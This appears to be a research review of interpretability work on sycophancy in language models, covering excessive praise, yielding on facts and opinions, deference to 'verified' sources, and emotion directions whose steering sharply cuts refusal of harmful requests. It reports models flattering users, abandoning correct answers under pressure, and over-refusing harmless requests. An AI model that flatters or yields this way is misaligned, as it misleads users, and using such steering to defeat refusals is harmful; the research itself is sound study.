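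### When praise is excessive

Researchers can check a model's agreement against whether the user's claim is true, but they have no such external standard for praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the user as a mathematics professor, since calling a professor "brilliant" for a simple subtraction is plainly excessive. In ordinary conversations, a researcher has to decide how much praise the user's contribution deserves.

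A follow-up study, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, proposes a way to do this:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

praise warranted = α σ(β₀ + β₁ (V − E))

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality one would expect from that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. σ is the same squeezing function that a linear probe uses, and the researchers fitted α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements. Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve an easy sum, so V is 1 for each. If E is 0.2 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, V − E is 0.8 for the child and 0.05 for the engineer, so "Great work!" may be fair praise for the child but excessive for the engineer. The full measure calculates the excess separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then combines them.

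By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3-30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but 0.3% of those about chemistry, and GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning.

The measure matched the researchers' labels well, with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. Two experienced teachers agreed with the researchers less closely, scoring an average of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.58 with each other. The exact rates therefore depend partly on whose standards one uses.

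The difference between subject areas is still large enough to matter. Flip rates are measured on questions with checkable answers, where excessive praise is rare. A model could keep every correct answer under pressure and still call a user's shallow moral argument unusually thoughtful. The follow-up measured only replies, so it cannot show whether the praise direction from the 2025 experiments produces this behaviour.

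### Yielding on facts and on opinions

Agreement itself may have more than one form. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared yielding on facts with yielding on opinions. In the factual conversations, a user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it. In the opinion conversations, the user expressed a strong view and the assistant disagreed or stayed neutral. The user then objected without giving a reason, using one of ten phrases such as "That's incorrect, and I'm sure of it".

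GPT-5-mini wrote the first exchange, including the assistant's initial position, and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the reply to the objection. For each kind of conversation, Baez and colleagues selected 500 replies that yielded and 500 that held firm, with the same average length. They trained probes and computed steering vectors on one kind, then tested them on both. The steering columns below give the largest change in the rate of yielding, in percentage points, across the strengths tested.

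| Model and kind of yielding | AUROC, same-kind probe | AUROC, other-kind probe | Change, same-kind vector | Change, other-kind vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, a direction from either factual or opinion conversations worked almost as well on the other kind, and the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.84. In Llama, probes and steering vectors lost much of their effect when applied to the other kind, and the cosine similarity was −0.11. Judged by whether each can be detected and changed without the other, factual and opinion yielding are close to one behaviour in Gemma and largely separate in Llama, though each Llama vector still had some effect on the other kind.

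Part of the similarity in Gemma may come from the wording of its replies. Baez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of the replies. In Gemma, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual yielding and 0.91 for opinion yielding, nearly matching the probes. In Llama, it reached 0.88 and 0.84. When Gemma gave in, its reply might include "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" about a fact and "You're right to push back" about an opinion. A direction that tracks such phrases would detect both kinds of yielding. Training the word classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer could be explained by wording, but Baez and colleagues report its results only within each kind.

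They also tested whether knowing about the separation helps to reduce yielding. In Llama, they compared one vector from a mixture of both kinds with two vectors whose strengths they could set independently:

h′ = h + a v(factual) + b v(opinion)

The lowest rates of yielding were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions with the single vector, and 9% and 7% with two vectors. These figures exclude settings where more than a tenth of replies became unclassifiable, a sign that steering had damaged the text.

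Some of this gain comes from having more settings to choose from. The mixed vector lies roughly between the two separate ones, so a search over a and b covers similar settings and many others, and should do at least as well. That could easily explain the fall from 11% to 9%. The fall in the opinion rate from 14% to 7% is more impressive, but the two minimums may come from different values of a and b, so the results do not show that one setting achieves both. Baez and colleagues did not run the comparison in Gemma, where there is less to gain because the two vectors are nearly parallel.

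### Three proposed modes of agreement

Baez and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish factual yielding from opinion yielding. It separated them perfectly in both models (AUROC 1.00), even though Gemma's directions for the two were nearly the same. One set of conversations opens with a factual claim and the other with an opinion, so a probe can separate them without detecting any difference in how the model yields. This result is a useful comparison for the study's other findings, which rely heavily on perfect separation.

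Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy modelled on human reasons for agreeing: warm (to preserve harmony), ingratiating (to win approval) and conflict-avoidant (to escape the consequences of disagreeing). They induced each mode in Gemma-2-9B with a fixed system prompt that described a person with that motive, and used a fourth prompt that described a balanced, honest person. They paired every prompt with the same 948 situations, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report.

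The replies were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini identified which of five prompts had produced a reply 57.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.5%, against 20% for guessing. The fifth prompt was an instruction to resist sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini identified 72.0% of ingratiating replies but only 48.6% of warm ones and 18.7% of conflict-avoidant ones. Linear probes on the activations, however, identified the mode perfectly at every layer from 14 on.

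The two figures are not comparable. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and had trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the language models judged the replies without such training. Every example of a mode also contained the same description of a person, so a probe could reach 100% by recognising the description, even when tested on new situations. Layer 14 was the earliest layer that Jain and colleagues examined, so the result does not show where the separation begins.

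To control for the repeated descriptions, they used 80 new scenarios with no description of a personality, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. The warm scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the ingratiating ones a chance of promotion or recognition, and the conflict-avoidant ones a threat of anger or retaliation. New probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22.

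This rules out the personality prompts as the only source of separation, but the scenarios are another possible source. Those labelled conflict-avoidant contain angry people and those labelled ingratiating contain rewards, so a probe that detected anger or rewards would score just as well. The control also measured only the prompt, so it cannot show that the model went on to agree in three different ways.

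In a more demanding test, Jain and colleagues applied the probes trained on the original prompts to the new scenarios. Without adjustment, the probes scored 35.0% at layer 18 and 45.0% at layer 22, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to a constant shift that the personality prompts add to the activations. After they standardised each set of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and peaked at 81.7% (49 of 60 scenarios) at layer 22.

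The adjusted probes therefore detected something that the two sets of prompts share. It could be a mode of sycophancy or the subject matter, since the conflict-avoidant description mentions backlash and disapproval and the matching scenarios depict them. A better control would hold the situation and the instructions constant, sort the model's replies by how it yielded, and compare the activations that preceded them.

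The interventions also leave open whether sycophancy is one direction or several. Adding eight directions per mode to a neutral run reproduced an average of 98% of the ingratiating prompt's effect, 86% of the warm prompt's and 40% of the conflict-avoidant prompt's. For the warm and conflict-avoidant modes, the standard deviation across situations was more than twice the full effect. Removing the directions barely changed the model's next-token predictions, but the removal affected only the last token at one layer, so later layers could still use the description in the system prompt. Jain and colleagues did not test whether steering could move the model from one mode to another.

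The three modes also had much in common. At layer 18, the three prompts produced average shifts with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, but none was specific to the ingratiating or conflict-avoidant mode. These results fit one main direction with variations better than three independent mechanisms.

Jain and colleagues also argue that the model is conflict-avoidant by default, because 84.7% of its neutral activations were closer to the conflict-avoidant mode than to the other two. But one of the three modes has to be closest to each activation, and the conflict-avoidant prompt may have changed the activations least. The neutral condition also used a description of a person, so it does not represent the model without instructions.

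### Differences between model families

Sycophancy about facts and opinions has something close to a single direction in Gemma-3-12B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. If a developer used a steering vector derived from conversations about facts to stop Gemma from yielding on opinions, it would work about as well as a vector made for opinions. In Llama it would have about a third of the effect, and testing it on factual questions would not reveal the problem.

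The reason for the difference is unclear. Baez and colleagues tested one model from each family, and the two also differ in size, training and the layer at which steering worked best. Researchers would need to test several sizes of each family to tell whether the family matters. One also cannot extrapolate to smaller models, because Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for yielding in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

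The way researchers define a direction can matter as much as the model. Pandey's near-right angle between opinion agreement and factual correctness and the +0.84 that Baez and colleagues found in Gemma could both hold in the same model, though they seem to conflict. Pandey found the factual direction by comparing true statements with false ones at the end of the prompt, so it reflects whether a statement is true. Baez and colleagues compared replies in which the model yielded with replies in which it held firm, at the end of the reply, so both of their directions reflect whether the model gave in.

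Model families in which these directions are arranged similarly can still respond differently to steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same arrangement of agreement and praise directions in all five models they studied, but steering praise had much larger side effects in Llama than in the two Qwen models. They did not steer the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. A developer who wants to reduce several forms of sycophancy would therefore need to measure each form in the model being steered, including those the steering vector was not meant to change.

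## How claims of authority are represented

Yielding to a user and yielding to a cited source may also be separate behaviours inside a model. This matters because assistants often answer from search results and other documents, and training a model not to defer to users might leave it just as likely to accept claims labelled "verified" in a document. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, looked for directions that carry each kind of deference and tested the effect of removing them.

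### The pull of a verified source

Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong option, and had them answer in a sentence. They then repeated the questions with a note in front that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option.

| Model | Right answers without the note | Flip rate with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 91% | 87.5% |
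| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97% | 0.6% |

Without the note, OLMo-3.1 did no better than chance, so many of its right answers may have been guesses, and dropping a guess is reasonable when a reliable source disagrees. The high flip rates of Grok-4.20 and Gemma-4 are more worrying because these models answered most of the questions correctly without the note.

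Models changed their answers more often when the wording claimed more authority. In all five open-weight models, "One source suggests the answer might be" caused the fewest flips and "According to the verified source" caused the most. In Gemma-4, about 13% of answers were wrong with the hedged wording, 21% with "It is strongly suggested that", and 67% with the verified source. Bayes' rule requires giving more weight to a reliable source, but these prompts give no evidence that the source was verified, and anyone can write that it was.

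Most models followed the source more readily than a user who wrote, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong option. The source raised GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers by 79.3 percentage points, compared with 20.8 for the user. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 79.6 and 0.8. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both. The user's "pretty sure" is weaker than the source's "verified", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who made the claim.

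### The authority direction

To find a direction for authority, Kumar and Chopra recorded activations for questions with no note (N), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (C), and with one endorsing the wrong answer (W). They then computed

v = (mean of h over C − mean of h over N) + (mean of h over W − mean of h over N)

and scaled the result to length 1. Including correct endorsements keeps the direction from simply encoding that the source is wrong. But both differences compare a prompt that contains an endorsement with one that does not, so v mainly represents the presence of an endorsement, whether right or wrong.

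Adding v to prompts without a note made four of the five open-weight models change right answers to wrong ones. These are the results at each model's most effective setting:

| Model | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.6% (1.7% when repeated) |

A direction computed from shuffled labels had no effect, and one computed from plain factual notes of the same length flipped at most 2.9% of answers.

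It is less clear that the steered models were deferring to anything. The prompt endorsed neither option, and v does not encode which option is wrong. With only two options, a model that was stopped from using its knowledge would get about half of its previously right answers wrong. Steering along random directions changed the results by no more than one or two points, so v is not just a general disturbance. Counting how many wrong answers became right would help show whether v causes deference or stops the model from using its knowledge.

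### Sources and users

Kumar and Chopra next computed one direction for sources and another for users. Each was the average activation when a source or user endorsed the wrong answer, minus the average without a cue. They removed each direction from the models' activations on both kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models gave the endorsed wrong answer.

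| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the answer | User endorses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5, removing either direction mainly affected deference to the matching speaker. The 16.1-point fall in GPT-OSS is large relative to its starting rate, since the model followed the user only about a third of the time before the removal. OLMo-3.1 meets only half of the standard for separate behaviours, because removing the user direction left deference to sources unchanged, but removing the source direction reduced deference to users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

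As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a third direction, for the model's default assistant persona. This changed these three models' results by less than three points, but in OLMo-2 it reduced deference to sources by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. They therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their conclusion.

The separation is surprising because the source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.995 in the three models. By definition, a source's endorsement shifts the average activation along the source direction. If the cosine similarity is c, removing the user direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of that shift. In GPT-OSS, where c is 0.995, 10% of the shift remains, yet the model followed the source almost as often as it did before the removal.

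Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly encode that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small difference between them determines each speaker's effect. They did not isolate the shared part to test this. Removing a direction by projection also deletes whatever lies along it when a prompt contains no endorsement, so removing one direction may have different side effects from removing the other.

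A second intervention, the attribution patch, avoids removing the shared part. Let s be the average shift that a source cue causes across its own tokens, and u the corresponding shift for a user cue. Kumar and Chopra computed

m = (s + u) / 2

d = (s − u) − the part of (s − u) that lies along m

The vector m is what the two cues have in common, so d contains only what distinguishes them. The researchers added or subtracted d at every token of the cue without changing the text. For example, they left the statement that the speaker was a verified expert source in the prompt, but moved the activations towards those for "The speaker is the user".

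Patching source prompts towards the user lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1. This removed 55 to 61% of the difference in agreement between the two speakers. The opposite patch raised agreement with the user by slightly more. The effects held in neighbouring layers and with two other wordings. Patches on random tokens in Qwen3.5 changed agreement by at most about half a point.

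These results show that who a claim is attributed to affects whether the models follow it. They don't fully separate the effect of the speaker's identity from the effect of the speaker's credentials, because the source was called a "verified expert" and the user had no stated credentials.

Models may learn to weigh a claim's source before they are trained as assistants. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo studied groups of models that exchange answers and found that layers 14 to 18 combine information about the channel through which a claim arrives and the strength of the consensus behind it. Base models from four families showed the same pattern as their assistant versions, and assistant training partly reduced yielding to social pressure.

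### Emotional tone and other settings

A verified-source note also sounds confident and positive, so the authority direction could reflect its tone. To test this, Kumar and Chopra used a dictionary of words rated for emotion to compute directions for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). The authority direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.103 with either. Removing both emotional directions barely changed deference to wrong sources in the four models tested. Removing the rest of the authority direction lowered it by 35 to 72 points. This rules out emotional tone as the main explanation for deference to these notes. The notes contained no flattery or emotional appeals, so the test doesn't cover those forms of pressure.

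The directions also worked in formats that were not used to find them. When the endorsement appeared in a system message or a retrieved document instead of a note, removing the source direction reduced agreement with it by about 20 to 31 points.

In another test, a user repeated a false premise over five turns. Kumar and Chopra measured how often models that had first rejected the premise later accepted it. Adding the authority direction raised this rate from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. With a second language model as judge, the increases were also large in both models, but there was almost no increase in the other three.

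The GPT-OSS result may partly reflect incoherent output. In one example, the steered model explained why cold wind supposedly has a higher pitch than warm wind, then began repeating itself. The judges checked only whether each reply corrected the premise, so they would count this kind of repetition as acceptance. Weaker steering at the same layer also reduced acceptance from 39% to 24%, whereas a direction that steadily increases deference should have raised it.

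Gemma-4 remains an exception. Incorrect sources strongly influenced it, and its activations moved further along the authority direction as the wording became more authoritative, but neither adding nor removing the direction reliably changed its answers. The direction seems to represent endorsements in Gemma-4 without controlling how the model responds to them.

### Authority without an added endorsement

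Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, separated the authority of a claim from its presence in the prompt. They compared prompts that made the same claim with high authority ("definitely") and low authority ("an unverified rumor"). They computed the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt using true claims, then tested this direction on false ones such as "The grass is definitely purple". In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%.

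To check whether the models use the direction without such a push, Shih and colleagues took matched high- and low-authority prompts and swapped only the values along the direction, at eight layers. The effects of the two swaps, high to low and low to high, added up to 68% of the gap between the answers to the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. A single swap therefore closed about 15 to 34% of the gap on average. This suggests that authority affects answers partly through this direction but mostly in other ways.

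The direction was also specific to its task. A direction computed from questions about colours closed 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for one computed from the materials questions. Kumar and Chopra's direction transferred better from trivia to other tasks, perhaps because trivia covers many subjects.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, derived a direction from writing style. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions on science, medicine and law in both an expert's and a novice's style, without mentioning an expert or a novice. For example, the expert-style answer described CRISPR-Cas9 as a "genome-editing technology", while the novice-style answer compared it to find-and-replace in a word processor. The direction is the average activation for the expert style minus the average for the novice style.

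Mammen and colleagues then gave models medical exam questions with a wrong answer endorsed by a "Board-Certified Physician". Subtracting the style direction moved accuracy back towards what it was without the endorsement. Adding it made endorsements from people with little expertise more persuasive. This suggests that models represent expert prose and professional titles in related ways. However, the two styles also differ in formality and vocabulary, and the researchers report no comparison with random directions.

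### Medical titles and averaged directions

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found seemingly the opposite on similar questions. A wrong hint from a physician lowered accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

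For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding that difference to the activation for the same question without a hint reproduced 63 to 82% of the flips. Adding the average difference across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no more than a random direction did. They conclude that the authority signal is specific to each question and that simple vectors cannot reduce this kind of yielding.

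Part of the average vector's failure follows from the test's design. The test counted only flips to the letter the physician had endorsed, which varied between questions. Each question's own vector contains that letter, but averaging cancels it out, so the average does not indicate which option to choose.

In a second test that avoids this problem, Joswin and colleagues took the average difference between physician and first-year-student prompts and added it to the student prompts, which do name a letter. They added it at the first layer from which the hinted answer stays ahead of the correct one. The effect was negligible, which is better evidence against a general direction for trust at that layer, but the claim of authority may already have influenced the answer by then. Kumar and Chopra removed their direction from Qwen3.5 at layer 5 of 64. Joswin and colleagues tested only adding the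 average difference, not removing it, so the two results are compatible.

They also argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer. Probes that identified the correct letter from activations with over 90% accuracy fell to about 5% when the model had changed its answer. But these probes may only be detecting the letter the model is about to give. In one example, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct urine values for a patient with diabetes and then chose an option that contradicted them, so it still had the knowledge needed for the right answer.

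### Why claimed expertise can seem not to matter

These results appear to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a user's stated expertise hardly changes agreement, but the studies compared different kinds of claims.

| Study | Who makes the claim | Lower and higher authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The user | Beginner, expert | Agreement changes by at most 4.4% |
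| Shih and colleagues | A first-person speaker | "I might be wrong", "I am certain" | About 1 point in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Shih and colleagues | No named speaker | "Unverified rumor", "definitely" | 14% and 90% follow the claim in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Mammen and colleagues | A third party | First-year student, physician | Accuracy falls by 1.9 and 35.6 points in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 |
| Kumar and Chopra | An unnamed source | "Might be", "verified" | 13% and 67% wrong answers in Gemma-4 |

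One likely reason is who makes the claim. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models discount users' claims about themselves because any user can claim authority. This fits the small effect of first-person certainty and the weaker response to Kumar and Chopra's "domain expert".

Wording probably matters too. Wang and colleagues mostly described a user's skill, such as being able to "work independently on common tasks", whereas Joswin and colleagues used recognised professional ranks. Endorsement of a wrong answer lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 1.9 points when it came from a first-year student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a board-certified physician. The largest increase came with certification, and Gemma-4 similarly responded most strongly to "verified". Models may react more to words that signal official approval than to finer differences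 in expertise.

Joswin and colleagues add that Wang and colleagues paired expertise with questions at random, so a user skilled in machine learning might offer an opinion on biology. In such cases, it is sensible to give the user's expertise little weight.

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and asked for a letter as the answer, so neither the choice of models nor the answer format explains the conflict. Joswin and colleagues also point out that their hint came after the question instead of before it, but in Kumar and Chopra's attribution experiment, moving the cue changed the difference between source and user by at most 2.2 points. None of these studies varied the speaker, the credential and the match to the subject separately, so the relative importance of these three factors is unknown.

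### Whether a model still follows sources that are right

Kumar and Chopra removed the authority direction as a defence, after subtracting the small part of it that overlapped with the assistant direction. They tested this defence on trivia and on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer that a source had endorsed.

| Model | Trivia, before | Trivia, after | PIQA, before | PIQA, after |
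|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7% | 5.2% | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9% | 44.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4% | 64.0% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | 53.3% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7% | 55.8% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

Only Qwen3.5 became highly resistant. For comparison, a standard sycophancy direction, tuned separately for each model, made three of the models prefer a source's wrong answer just 3.3 to 17.0 percentage points less often.

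The size of the effect is uncertain outside Qwen3.5. In the emotional-tone experiment, a similar removal two layers later brought GPT-OSS down to 5.0% on trivia. In one set of stored results, GPT-OSS's PIQA rate after removal is 6.2%, not 73.0%. The scoring was also lenient in places. One OLMo-3.1 reply counted as a recovery even though it said Barack Obama was born in 1959 before adding a tag with the correct year.

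Kumar and Chopra found no clear loss of ability on 300 difficult questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) or 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Scores changed by −4.0 to +0.5 points, but with so few questions the true losses could be as large as 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. Neither set measures how well a model uses a source.

Kumar and Chopra say they did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources after the direction is removed, which is the most important open question. Removing it probably reduces that benefit somewhat, because they computed the direction from correct and wrong endorsements together. In Gemma-4, directions computed from correct endorsements alone and from wrong ones alone had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. If the other models are similar, removing the direction would weaken the effect of both kinds of endorsement. Kumar and Chopra propose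 measuring the rejection of false claims and the use of correct evidence together in future work.

Mammen and colleagues did test correct endorsements, though they report no results for steering on them. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 38.1 points of accuracy when a physician endorsed the right answer and lost 35.6 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. Following the physician therefore helps overall if the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be

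0.9 × 38.1 − 0.1 × 35.6 ≈ 30.7 points

A defence that ended this deference altogether would give up all of that gain.

Removing the authority direction could impair more than a model's response to endorsements. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) obtained a direction that controls whether a model answers from memory or from the text it is given, by comparing questions alone with the same questions preceded by a passage containing a false answer. Pushing four models towards the text improved their performance on tasks that depend on retrieved documents, earlier conversation or explicit rules. If the authority direction overlaps with this one, removing it could make a model worse at all three kinds of task. Kumar and Chopra's plain factual notes caused few flips, which suggests that the two directions differ, but a direct comparison is needed to establish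 whether they do.

A better defence would reduce deference only when the source is likely to be wrong and the model is likely to be right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same evidence can help a model on problems it struggles with and hurt it on problems it can already solve, so a defence needs to consider more than the source's reliability. Models may also identify the more reliable source without using that information in their answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better track record 99 to 100% of the time, but swapping the track records changed their answers by at most 4 percentage points.

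## Flattery, emotional appeals and urgency

Flattery, pleas and deadlines, unlike claims of authority, usually provide no evidence about whether an answer is right, so if they change a model's answer, they must do so in some other way. They might act through the model's representation of emotion. Kumar and Chopra's test of emotional tone did not cover flattery or pleading, but other researchers have steered models along directions that represent emotions and found that this changes how often the models refuse and how often they agree.

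### Two axes of emotion

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Lihao Sun, Lewen Yan and colleagues looked for these two axes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Annotators had labelled about 211,000 short texts as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions, and the researchers kept the texts with a single label. For each emotion, they computed the difference in means between its texts and the neutral ones.

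They then asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words from −1 to 1 for valence and arousal. Llama rated joy at 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger at −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness at −0.80 and −0.60.

To connect the vectors with the ratings, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then fitted the weighted sum of these directions that best predicted the valence ratings:

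valence axis = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + β₃u₃ + …

Each u is one of the directions and each β is its weight. The arousal axis was fitted in the same way, and the two axes were made perpendicular.

In Llama, the emotions' positions along the axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. This is a weak test, because the researchers had fitted the axes to those same 27 ratings. The correlation with human ratings of 44,728 English words was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between words. The researchers note that how agitated a word sounds depends on its context. Even so, the arousal axis is less well validated than the valence axis, although it had more consistent effects on behaviour.

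### Less refusal and more agreement

The researchers steered Llama along the arousal axis and measured how often it refused requests and agreed with a user's stated opinion. The requests were harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless but alarming-sounding ones from XSTest and OKTest. Three multiple-choice tests measured agreement.

| Test | Measure | Lower arousal | No steering | Higher arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
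| HarmBench | Refusal | about 94% | 87% | 5% |
| XSTest | Refusal | 86% | 8% | – |
| OKTest | Refusal | 86% | 20% | – |
| Political questions | Agreement | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Philosophy questions | Agreement | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Questions about language research | Agreement | 84% | 97% | – |

Steering towards higher arousal made the model less likely to refuse and more likely to agree, while steering along random directions had almost no effect. The effect of valence was less consistent. Steering towards unpleasantness lowered agreement on the political questions from 78% to 47%, but on the questions about language research, steering in either direction lowered agreement.

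The refusal figures come from a steering strength of 0.45, at which 29 to 71% of outputs were broken, meaning they were no longer normal text. Broken outputs don't count as refusals, so they may explain much of the drop in HarmBench refusals to 5%. At a strength of 0.30, the model refused 59.5% of the harmful requests. Below 0.20, under 2% of outputs were broken, but the effects were small. For example, at 0.10 refusals fell only from 86.5% to 82.5%.

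Qwen3-14B provides cleaner evidence. Steering it toward higher arousal lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 89.5% to 67.0%, steering it toward lower arousal raised the rate to 95.5%, and almost all of its output stayed normal. The steering had to be about seven times as strong as for Llama. The paper reports that both effects appear in all three models, but its detailed figures for the Qwen models cover only refusal.

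As a defence, lowering arousal reduces both compliance with harmful requests and agreement with users, but it also raises over-refusal on XSTest from 8% to 86%. Steering along a refusal direction has the same weakness.

### Word choice or yielding

The researchers' explanation is that words typical of refusal and words typical of compliance lie in different emotional regions. Llama starts 83% of its refusals with "I", mostly as part of "I can't", and often starts compliant replies with "Here" or "Yes". A word's score depends on its row in W, the matrix that the logit lens uses. Leaving out a normalisation step, adding a times the arousal axis to the final activation therefore changes a word's score by

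change in logit = a × (row of W for that word · arousal axis)

If the rows for "Here" and "Yes" point further towards high arousal than the row for "can't", steering upwards favours compliance from the first word, and the rest of the reply follows. The researchers call this lexical mediation. In Llama, the probability of starting with a refusal word closely tracked the rate of refusal on harmful requests:

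| Steering along the arousal axis | Probability of a refusal word first | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

One would expect the same match if arousal changed the model's decision and the first word only expressed it. To test whether the words themselves matter, the researchers recorded the scores of 21 typical words at the start of each reply and held them there for the rest of it. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. But "I" scores very high at the start of a refusal, and keeping its score there could garble the sentences that follow. Freezing random words would not do this because their scores are low.

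The researchers' figures do not support their further conclusion that the effect of steering collapses when these words are frozen. With the words frozen, a slight reduction in arousal raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0%, a larger gain than the rise from 86.5% to 90.0% without freezing. The frozen scores came from the steered model, so they may already have included the effect of steering.

The geometry is also unclear. On average, the refusal and compliance words differed by 0.023 along the valence axis and by only about 0.007 along the arousal axis. By these averages, valence would be the stronger control over refusal, but arousal was the more consistent one. The averages also conflict with the angle the paper reports for the gap between the two groups of words, which would make arousal the larger part of that gap.

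Lexical mediation also cannot directly explain why arousal changed agreement with users' opinions, because a model answering a multiple-choice question agrees by picking an option, not by shifting from "sorry" to "Here". All the direct evidence for the theory concerns refusal. If the agreement results hold up, arousal must affect more than the choice of these words, and the researchers allow for other pathways.

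None of this yet shows that arousal is how models yield to pressure. That would require showing that a pressuring message raises arousal inside the model and that removing the increase restores the refusal. In the paper's closest test, the researchers put bad news such as "Your friend Bob is sick" in front of requests. All 15 such sentences moved the activations towards unpleasant and calm, and the one with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. A sad story may therefore make this model more cautious rather than more compliant. These sentences contained no request, however, so they are not quite emotional appeals.

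### Positive emotion and approval-seeking

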